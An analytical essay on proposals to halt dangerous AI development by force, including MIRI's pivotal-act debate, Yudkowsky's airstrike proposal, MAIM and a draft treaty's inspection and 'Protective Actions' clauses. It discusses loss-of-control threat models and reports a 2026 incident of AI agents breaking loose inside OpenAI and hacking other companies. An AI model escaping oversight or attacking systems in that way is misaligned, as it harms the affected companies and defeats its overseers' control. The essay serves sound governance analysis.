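# Stopping Dangerous AI Development by Force: The Proposals, Their Precedents and Their Ethics

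## What does it mean to stop an AI project by force?

Stopping an AI project by force means disabling it against its owners' will because others judge it too dangerous to continue. The methods range from police raids and chip seizures to sabotage and a military strike on the data center. Some researchers and strategists argue that governments should prepare to use force in case law and diplomacy fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case to the general public in a 2023 TIME article. Two more detailed proposals followed in 2025. One was a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. The other was Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rival powers threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

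The fear is that a project will build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across a wide range of tasks, would probably come first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that several American developers openly say they are trying to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive work.

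### Chips, data centres and training runs

Engineers build the leading AI models with deep learning. They set up a large network of simple computations in successive layers, feed it data, and let an automated process adjust the numbers inside the network until the outputs improve. These numbers are called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft treaty, that no one can tell from the weights why a model made a particular choice, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal. That opacity is a large part of why people worry about controlling such systems.

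The training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. More computing has steadily produced better models. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) estimate in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that the largest current models used more than ten billion times as much computing as the largest models of 2010.

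Arithmetic on that scale takes many thousands of specialised chips working together, along with a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database from a research group that tracks the industry, describes the resulting data centres as warehouses that consume as much power as small cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest, the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

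The supply of the chips themselves is even more concentrated. One company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced processors, and just three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory they use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track every new AI chip or, if necessary, halt production altogether.

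An outsider could conceivably use force against AI development, unlike against a dangerous theorem, because the work depends on physical targets. These include a supply chain with a few chokepoints and a handful of enormous buildings visible from orbit.

Satellites may miss facilities below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though they reliably pick out larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's search, which covered only large sites, had located the facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A training run may also use only part of a data centre. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so a dangerous project could become smaller and harder to find. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise notes,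 in discussing sabotage, that AI projects are visible and vulnerable today because training takes so many chips, and that this could change.

### Loss of control and domination

The proposals respond to two fears, loss of control and domination. Loss of control means an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, escapes their oversight, and disempowers or kills humanity. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, regard this as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and they treat it as separate from misuse by terrorists, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. Domination means the AI does what its owner wants, and the owner uses it to subdue everyone else. Strategists speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one state could get its way in every field and stay dominant indefinitely.

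It is doubtful whether AI could deliver such an advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that AGI would not provide a reliable disarming first strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test a plan for either in the real world, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and other means of delivery. But Karl Mueller observes in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may still attack.

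*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, combines the two fears. If a rival loses control of its AI, everyone's survival is at risk, and if the rival keeps control, its competitors' survival is at risk. A state therefore has a motive to intervene even if it doesn't know which outcome is coming. This is a strong point about motive, but it obscures how much the choice of whom to stop depends on which fear a state is acting on.

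Fear of losing control of AI and fear of domination by a foreign power give reasons to stop different projects. Suppose a company in a friendly democracy is close to superintelligence and has no reliable way to control it. Someone who fears loss of control has as much reason to stop that company as a project in a hostile state, because the danger comes from the AI itself. Someone who fears foreign domination has no reason to stop it. If a hostile government has an AI that obeys it perfectly, fear of domination gives the strongest possible reason to attack, and fear of losing control gives none. The two fears also differ when a government destroys a rival's data centre and goes on training its own model. This is at least a coherent response to possible domination, but it makes no sense as a response to loss of control unless the government has good evidence that its own project is safer.

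What would make force unnecessary also depends on whether the danger comes from a rival state or from an AI that nobody controls. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the risk of attack by credibly committing not to threaten other nations' survival, even if it gained the power to do so. They admit that such promises are hard to believe when the prize is so large, though a rival unsure about American capabilities and intentions might need only modest reassurance. No such promise would help against an uncontrolled AI; the project would have to be stopped or shown to be safe.

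If countries go to war over AGI, the most likely motive may have little to do with saving humanity. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms, but found an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more plausible than an attack to prevent one. In an attack to preserve a monopoly, the leading country would strike a country that was catching up, protecting the world's most advanced project from competition.

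The fears converge on one kind of project, an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one AI that can do world-class AI research at a hundred times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. The state that started the process might gain an unbeatable lead, or lose control of systems that were changing faster than anyone could check them. Someone worried about either outcome would want to intervene before the recursion got under way.

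### From one project to the use of force

The argument for coercion starts from a claim about danger and reaches force in four steps.

1. One project anywhere could endanger everyone. For Scher and colleagues this holds of any actor who builds superintelligence, in any country. They lean on expert opinion as well as on their own reasoning: in a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. A reader who thinks the true figure is close to zero can get off here, because everything later depends on it.
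2. A voluntary halt leaves the least cautious free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.
3. A halt therefore needs enforcement, which means that governments must know where the chips are, check what people do with them, and have some answer to those who refuse.
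4. Enforcement may end in force. Inspectors can expose a government that cheats in secret, but they cannot stop one that openly defies the rules. For that case Scher and colleagues begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and then allow states to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means. Hendrycks and colleagues are blunter: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

Given its starting point, this argument supports enforcement fairly well. Domestic law works the same way, since the police eventually step in when a person keeps ignoring fines. The argument is much weaker as a case for any actual strike, which would need separate evidence that the attack would stop the project and that any war that might follow would be less bad than letting the project continue.

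People who accept the danger also disagree about how to respond to it. Scher and colleagues want a treaty, with force as the backstop. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would hold, because militaries want the hazardous capabilities it would forbid. They propose that rival powers deter one another directly by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher compare the two approaches and rate mutual sabotage as carrying a high risk of war and a moderate risk of loss of control. They rate a coordinated halt low on both. These are the judgements of two people who favour the halt, and their comparison leaves out the hard part, getting the great powers to agree to one.

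### Measures and actors

Only the stronger measures for stopping an AI project count as "force". The mildest measures are the ordinary tools of regulation. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, would punish those caught with smuggled AI chips with fines, criminal charges or a ban on further purchases. Chip denial comes next: governments refuse to export advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to a country or company they distrust. This can deprive a project of new chips over time but does nothing about those already delivered. Economic sanctions and visa bans put pressure on the state behind a project rather than on the project itself.

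Sabotage is covert or deniable disruption, by cyber or physical means. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch an escalation ladder that places it above espionage and below open cyberattack, followed by armed strikes on data centres or their power plants and, at the top, wider hostilities. They think strikes on buildings would probably be unnecessary. Seizure is harder to place on such a ladder because the force it requires varies. A government may need only a court order and a few officers to seize chips at home, but it would have to send soldiers across a border to seize them in another country against that country's will.

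That difference shows how much depends on who acts. Four kinds of actor come up in the debate:

- A state at home has courts, police and recognised authority over the companies on its territory. Shutting down a domestic data centre might be wise or foolish, but it is law enforcement.
- A treaty coalition can claim its members' consent, at least for measures they signed up to. It has no such consent from a country that stayed out, and Scher and colleagues direct their nonproliferation efforts mainly at countries outside the agreement.
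- A single state acting abroad has neither authority over the project nor anyone's consent. It has to appeal to its own defence, and the target may well see an act of war.
- A private person who attacks a laboratory or its staff has no public authority of any kind, and commits a crime. Both the MIRI treaty and the MAIM scheme reserve force for states.

The phrase "rogue project" tends to blur these distinctions. It can mean a project run by a company that breaks its own country's law, by a treaty member that cheats, or by a country that never accepted the rules and has only alarmed its rivals. Calling the last kind rogue assumes that the rules bind that country, which is the point in dispute.

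### Between pre-emptive and preventive force

People who debate the use of force by states have long distinguished two kinds of first strike. Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Preventive force is used against a danger that is expected later. England joined the War of the Spanish Succession in 1702 largely to keep France from gaining control of Spain and its empire, though no French invasion of England was under way. Most writers are far readier to excuse pre-emption than prevention. An essay from the Carnegie Council attributes this to evidence rather than principle, because visible preparations for war are better evidence of an enemy's plans than a guess about the distant future.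 Pre-emptive wars are also rare, and the same essay cites a count by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found only three in a century.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, condemns merely preventive attacks but does not require the enemy to be about to fire. Walzer thinks that even in 1967 Egypt probably did not intend to begin the fighting. Walzer's test, "sufficient threat", has three parts: a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk.

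An unfinished AI project meets some of these tests better than others. The case for a strike is strongest on the danger of waiting, since a recursion might move quickly and, as Hendrycks and colleagues stress, humanity could not return to a safer arrangement after losing control. The case is weakest on intent. If the fear is loss of control, nobody intends any injury, and the developers may sincerely hope to cure diseases. Intent matters a great deal if the fear is domination, but outsiders can only guess at it, and Patell and Guest point out that a government's aims may change once overwhelming power comes within reach.

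On preparation, a training run falls somewhere in the middle, since it is further along than a vague ambition but looks much like ordinary commerce from outside. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. For most of a project's life, then, a strike on it would be closer to preventive than to pre-emptive force. It would move towards pre-emption only as evidence built up that a dangerous system was nearly complete. An agreement limiting training could also bring a strike closer to pre-emption, because Walzer counts the preparations of a normal arms race as a threat only if they break a limit that the parties have formally or tacitly accepted. Without such a limit, a very large training run is a lawful business activity, even if it alarms other countries. If the country had signed a treaty forbidding the run, others could cite it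 as a breach, although Walzer's other two tests would still apply.

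## Who proposed it, and what exactly did they say?

### Butler's war on the machines

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published the best-known early call for war on machines. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June under the pen name Cellarius.

In a text collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery. He traced every machine back to the lever and noted that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that this power would one day do for machines what intellect did for humans, and that people would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected the machines to treat us kindly, because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build their young. He nonetheless wrote that "war to the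 death should be instantly proclaimed against them" and wanted every machine destroyed, without exception. He argued that anyone who called this impossible was proving that our servitude had already begun.

Like Butler, later writers insist on a ban without exceptions and worry that the chance to act will pass. But Butler warned of domestication rather than extinction, and he didn't consider who would fight this war or how. He also didn't mean the proposal seriously. In 1865 he published a second piece in the same newspaper that called the first a mistake and described machines as extra limbs of the human body. When he reworked the idea for his novel *Erewhon*, some critics thought he was mocking Darwin, so he wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to apologise. He called his own theory about machines "obviously absurd", said he had first developed it "for mere fun", and explained that he had put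 it in the novel to show how a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His explanation is probably a reason for anyone who cites him as a forerunner to be wary of long chains of plausible steps.

### Bostrom's last resort

Serious debate about using force against a new technology began in the early atomic age, when Bertrand Russell considered threatening the Soviet Union with war to bring the bomb under international control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in general terms in 2002. His *Existential Risks* surveys dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its future, and recommends that states keep "a last-resort readiness for preemptive action".

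Bostrom argues that because agreement among all countries is slow and sometimes impossible, a powerful country or a coalition may have to act without it, for its own good and everyone else's, even if that infringes another country's sovereignty. He calls such action pre-emptive, though "preventive" would be more accurate for much of it.

Bostrom's worked example is the assembler, a machine that builds objects atom by atom. Suppose one laboratory has built one and others will soon follow, because most of the research is public. Suppose also that a self-replicating device that destroys the biosphere is much easier to build than a defence against it. Sooner or later a hostile state or a lone psychopath will release such a device. Bostrom would have responsible countries restrict the use of assemblers until defences are ready, and monitor one another's compliance. They would press other countries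 to join and, if persuasion failed, use force or the threat of force to make them sign.

To justify that last step, Bostrom argues that a government that goes ahead without adequate regulation has already committed an act of aggression, even if it has hurt no one. He writes that it puts the rest of the world in more danger than if it had fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. But he adds that the attackers should use no more force than they need, and that they might owe compensation to the people of the target country, many of whom bear little responsibility for what their leaders did. He wanted this debate to happen early because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen a danger demonstrated, and in this case the demonstration might itself end humanity.

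Bostrom did not apply this passage to AI, though it reads today as if he had AI in mind. A page later he names superintelligence as a technology worth promoting, because it could help people survive other dangers, including nanotechnology. His argument also assumes that inaction would lead "with high probability" to catastrophe, and whether that is true of AI is the main thing people disagree about.

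In another respect, AI fits his scheme better than his own example does. Bostrom doubted that anyone could make a ban completely effective for a technology that needs neither rare materials nor large plants. Today's leading AI projects need scarce chips and enormous buildings, so a ban on them would be easier to enforce.

In later work Bostrom compared human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. If the urn contains one, good behaviour by most countries isn't enough to prevent that destruction.

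### The pivotal act

Bostrom expected governments to do the enforcing. People around MIRI spent years discussing what they called a pivotal act, in which the first group to build a powerful AI that it could control would use it to stop everyone else from building one. They reasoned that building one safe AI doesn't make the next one safe. A careless rival may catch up with a careful laboratory within months or a few years, so the careful laboratory would have to use its lead to prevent that.

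The usual example of a pivotal act is "melt all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that train and run most large AI models. An AI would design microscopic machines that spread around the world and destroy all of these chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the example well known but denied that he was recommending it. His June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* described it as a rough measure of how powerful an AI would have to be to keep anybody else from destroying the world. He thought people were unwilling to discuss any of the real candidates for a pivotal act.

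Even as an illustration, it is startling. A private group would destroy property in every country without anyone's consent, whereas an airstrike on one data centre would violate one country's sovereignty.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher in Berkeley, criticized the idea in an April 2022 essay called *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He objected to the planning itself, whether or not anyone carried it out. He argued that a laboratory planning to shut down all the others needs staff who will accept an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will notice and stop cooperating with it. As it grows, its own people will wonder which of their colleagues might turn against the plan. Once it has a powerful AI, the laboratory will be under pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves or strike first. Competitors who learn of the plan have the same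 reason to hurry, so the plan intensifies the race it was meant to end.

Critch did not reject force altogether, but he argued that it matters a great deal who uses it. He argued that AI developers should help legitimate public institutions police dangerous projects instead of appointing themselves to do it.

Yudkowsky's side answered that the gentler alternatives would fail. In *AGI Ruin*, he argued that nobody had named anything an AI weak enough to be safe could do that would stop the next developer. He also had little faith in governments. He told people who were counting on policy to first try to get a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, before moving on to the much harder problem of AI.

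This deals with only half of Critch's objection. Even if every other plan is hopeless, this one would still create distrust and haste, which would be especially dangerous in a laboratory that wrongly believed it had its AI under control.

By then Yudkowsky had more or less given up on success. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of his later book, describes a post of 1 April 2022 in which he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". His stated reason was that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people intend.

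### The TIME article

A year later Yudkowsky took his case to governments and the public in an article for TIME, published on 29 March 2023. The same day, an open letter called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky had refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In the article he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that people would have to get it right on the first critical try because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

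His list of what governments should do runs in roughly this order:

1. Stop all new large training runs, indefinitely and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
2. Shut down all the large GPU clusters, the "computer farms" where companies refine the most powerful AIs.
3. Cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as training methods become more efficient.
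4. Make immediate agreements between countries so that the forbidden work cannot simply move abroad.
5. Track every GPU sold.
6. If intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky proposes force in a single sentence, at the end of a paragraph that is otherwise about regulation. He goes further in the next paragraph. He wants diplomats to state openly that keeping AI from wiping out humanity matters more than preventing "a full nuclear exchange", and he says allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is what it takes to reduce the risk of large training runs.

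Yudkowsky based his argument only on the loss of human control over AI. He wrote that superhuman AI "can have no true owner" and would kill everyone in the United States and China. Under his proposal, if the United States moved first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. A government that bombed a rival's data centre but kept its own running would violate the proposal.

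Some readers took the article as a call for nuclear strikes, and others as a call for violence in general. Yudkowsky answered on Twitter over the next two days, and reprints of the article now include his replies.

On 30 March he addressed the charge of violence. He argued that every law ultimately rests on force, and that an effective treaty may bring sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He had stated these harms openly so that critics could argue the treaty wasn't worth them. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, a distinction he returned to in a 2026 essay on law and violence.

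In the reply of 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that he had meant conventional strikes, and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He wanted governments to accept the risk that the other side might retaliate with nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on its data centre. He said he was being so explicit because he thought unclear threats had helped to start both world wars. In his view, a coalition that means to strike should therefore announce it well in advance.

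He is right about the article's wording. It names airstrikes and does not propose that anyone use a nuclear weapon first. But his explanation is in one way more alarming than the article, where he wrote of "some risk" of a nuclear exchange. Two days later he imagined that Britain, the United States and China had come to believe large training runs might annihilate humanity, while Russia was building a large GPU cluster. Such a coalition, he wrote, would not find it in its interest to let Russia continue even if Russian nuclear retaliation were certain. He presented this as a description of how states with that belief would reason, and as a reason to warn Russia early. His scheme still covers a strike by states that know nuclear war will follow.

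### What he left open

Yudkowsky meant the threat to apply to states that never signed. The airstrike sentence is about "a country outside the agreement", so "rogue" here includes a country that has broken no promise. In his reply of 31 March, he agreed with his critics that treaties normally bind only those who join them, and called a threat against an outsider "extraordinary". He offered one precedent, Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, which he said may have kept Iraq from getting nuclear weapons before it invaded Kuwait.

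That doesn't show that a non-signatory has any duty to obey, and he didn't claim it did. He made the practical argument that a plan needing every country's signature would be impossible, whereas a coalition of nuclear powers could decide to act even if Russia refused to join. His proposal differs from a purely treaty-based approach in this respect. His comparison with domestic law is also weakest here, because no government has the authority over Russia that a state has over its citizens.

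He was vaguer about what would trigger a strike. In the article, the trigger is building a "GPU cluster" of unspecified size, while in the later reply it is a data centre that "might kill everyone on Earth". Plenty of large clusters run weather models or serve existing chatbots, and he did not explain how an outsider would tell them from dangerous ones. Perhaps he meant that any cluster above the legal ceiling counts as dangerous, since in his view nobody can calculate where the critical threshold lies. That would be consistent, but it would make the trigger much broader than the reply suggests.

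He also did not say who would decide. His only standard of evidence was "if intelligence says," and he proposed no body to check the intelligence or hear the accused country's side. The airstrike sentence includes no warning, deadline or prior sanctions, though his emphasis on clear advance notice implies that he wanted some warning. An opinion article has no room for most of these details, but a government would need all of them before it could act on the proposal, and a rival would need them to know how to avoid being bombed.

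The largest gap is that Yudkowsky did not say whether the United States should attack Chinese data centres if China refused to join. He placed China inside the coalition and used Russia as his example of a holdout. Taken literally, his rule for countries outside the agreement would apply to China too, and the likely result would be a far worse war. But he seems to have thought the plan would be possible only if China took part.

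He called the proposal a last resort and said he had spent twenty years trying to create other options. He did not expect anyone to adopt it, and wrote that he expected instead that "we all die".

### From the article to the book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, stated the position most fully for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, summarizes the book's central claim as being that the major AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares limit this claim to AI built with anything like current techniques and current understanding.

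Their policy demand is the TIME programme with some of the missing details added. They want governments to gather advanced chips in places where observers from several treaty powers can monitor them. They suggest a very low limit, under which nobody could keep more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods, since these let people do more with fewer chips.

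The book still calls for the threat of force, but in a more careful sequence. If a country outside the agreement starts building a dangerous data centre, the allied powers should tell it that they are frightened and ask it to stop. If it continues, they should warn that they will destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional strikes. They should not back down even if the country threatens nuclear retaliation. Compared with the 2023 article, the book adds a request, a warning and some methods short of bombing. It still lets a coalition bind countries that never agreed and judge its own disputes with them.

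Because the limit is so low, most of the enforcement would fall to inspectors, customs officers and police. Nine GPUs fit in a garage, and satellites may miss even a site with a thousand times as many. Airstrikes could only be relevant to the few sites that are big enough to find from outside and are protected by a government that refuses to close them.

This programme no longer includes a pivotal act. In September 2025 MIRI (2025) considered what would happen if the world banned all frontier AI development except for one project under tight international control. It concluded that "by far the likeliest outcome" was still that everyone dies. If even a careful, closely supervised team would lose control of its AI, no laboratory can plan to build one first and use it to stop the rest. Governments would have to stop everyone with the tools they already have. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues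 (2025) therefore put their hope in "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" in *The Problem*, a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write.

This removes Critch's worry about a laboratory that secretly plans to disarm the others, and it gives the decision to governments, as he had wanted. The wider problem of distrust remains, because a country that hears a rival coalition announce plans to destroy data centres may well suspect that the coalition wants to keep its lead.

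On the book's first anniversary, 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) reviewed the past year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They recounted how Anthropic's Mythos model had the hacking ability of a nation-state. AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, and OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of that month. As a sign of political interest, they noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy of the book in Congress in January.

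The summer's incidents are good evidence that developers may not notice when they have crossed a dangerous line, which was one of Yudkowsky's complaints in 2023. A leading company lost control of its agents for weeks, and outsiders learned how bad it was only later. The incidents are much weaker evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone, since people did regain control, and they provide little evidence about whether bombing a data centre would help.

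In his September 2026 essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares called for immediate action on the warning signs. The following month Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. An estimate that high makes almost any enforcement risk look acceptable. Someone who puts the danger at one in a hundred could accept much of the programme, including chip tracking and inspections, and still refuse to risk a nuclear war for it.

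## How would a treaty against superintelligence be enforced?

Yudkowsky's 2023 article left open who would decide on a strike, on what evidence and after what warning. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team tried to answer these questions in a draft treaty of fifteen articles, each with a commentary. They describe many of the draft's numbers as guesses that still need study. MIRI's *Summary* presents the treaty as a way to avoid war. It argues that states that understand the danger may attack a superintelligence project even without a treaty, so the treaty should give them inspections and a way to settle disputes first.

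### What the treaty forbids

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report the plan in advance, open its code and data to supervised review, and get written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before the treaty. Many of those models have published weights that nobody can withdraw.

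The ceiling is deliberately low, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train another at that scale. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but they chose to limit the computing used to train it because anyone can count operations, while no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

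Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. This number follows from the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the threshold for reporting a training run, and about two years to perform 10^24, the threshold at which training is banned.

That arithmetic holds only if training methods do not improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, then a little over four years after signing, a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce the same ability as a run of 10^24 FLOP did at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, though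 research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Article VIII of the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader and restricts all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning.

The United States and China would run the system. They would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which makes what the draft calls "proactive" decisions by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates the monitoring. The agency's head could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

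### Inspectors and evidence

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Under the MIRI draft, each member must first list the location, type and number of the chips in every cluster above the limit within 120 days, then update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors monitor the declared sites continuously, using cameras and readings of power use and network traffic. Training an AI requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does, so inspectors could prevent training but still allow finished AIs to run by requiring slow cables. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

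Evidence would also come from people. Whistleblowers would get confidential reporting channels and asylum for themselves and their families. Officials would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Measures like these feed fears of surveillance.

Critics doubt that these measures would bind China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American companies will obey the law while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese ones do not. The draft treaty assumes distrust, so this objection is less serious than it would be for a treaty based on trust. The draft provides for separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts and gives both governments everything the technical agency learns, which would make large-scale cheating hard to hide. Scher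 and colleagues concede, however, that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and that work on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher also acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

More inspection does not necessarily solve the problem. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept and did not come from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors. Daley expects the problem to be worse for AI,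 because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other side's secrets, and better tools for analysing the data expose still more.

A country's rivals would learn from the chip register where all its large clusters are. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since chips gathered in known places are easier to disable if their owner breaks the rules. But a government deciding whether to sign might reasonably see the register as a list of targets.

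### From complaint to inspection

If one member suspects another of cheating, the draft procedure runs as follows.

1. **Complaint.** The accuser notifies the suspected country, the council and the head of the technical agency. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. **Inspection.** If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the council agrees by consensus, the host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused have to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.
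3. **Penalties.** If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

A member with credible information can skip the first step and ask for an inspection at once. Otherwise the wait is about six days. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s would exceed the compute ceiling in about 28 hours. In six days they would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat more than training DeepSeek-R1 took. The procedure is therefore too slow to prevent a first violation, but it may be fast enough to prevent a dangerous one, since the same cluster would need nearly four months to reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling.

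The need for consensus is the bigger obstacle. With only the United States and China on the council, inspecting a site in either country requires the vote of the government under suspicion. Either government could also block an inspection of an ally. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, would have abolished the veto over punishment for this reason. Scher and colleagues probably had little choice but to require consensus, because neither power is likely to join a body that the other could turn against it. But this makes the procedure less effective against the two powers and their allies than against countries that matter less.

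### Protective Actions

Article XII covers what happens when milder measures fail. "Protective Actions" include cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of its chips, and military attacks that disable or destroy its hardware. A member may use them against any state or other actor, whether or not it has joined the treaty, on these conditions:

- **Credible evidence.** The target is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to.
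- **Necessity and proportion.** The action must be necessary to prevent that work and in proportion to it.
- **Last resort.** Measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".
- **Limited aims.** The attacker may not annex territory, change the regime or take resources. It must minimise harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
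- **Public statement.** At the start, or as soon as security permits, the attacker explains its purpose, names its targets and states what would make it stop.
- **Stopping rule.** The action ends when the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat is over.
- **No reprisals.** Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, impose sanctions over it or treat it as aggression.
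- **Later review.** The council judges whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed, and it can penalise the attacker if not.

The evidence condition is easier to meet than it looks. Proving that someone aims to build superintelligence would be very hard, so under the definitions in Article II, any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is presumed to be an attempt to build it. The attacker has to show how large a training run was, but doesn't have to prove the developers' intent, which was the weakest part of the case for a strike under Walzer's test. A country that never signed has no reason to accept that definition. The draft also sets no standard for credible evidence and doesn't require anyone to check the evidence before an attack.

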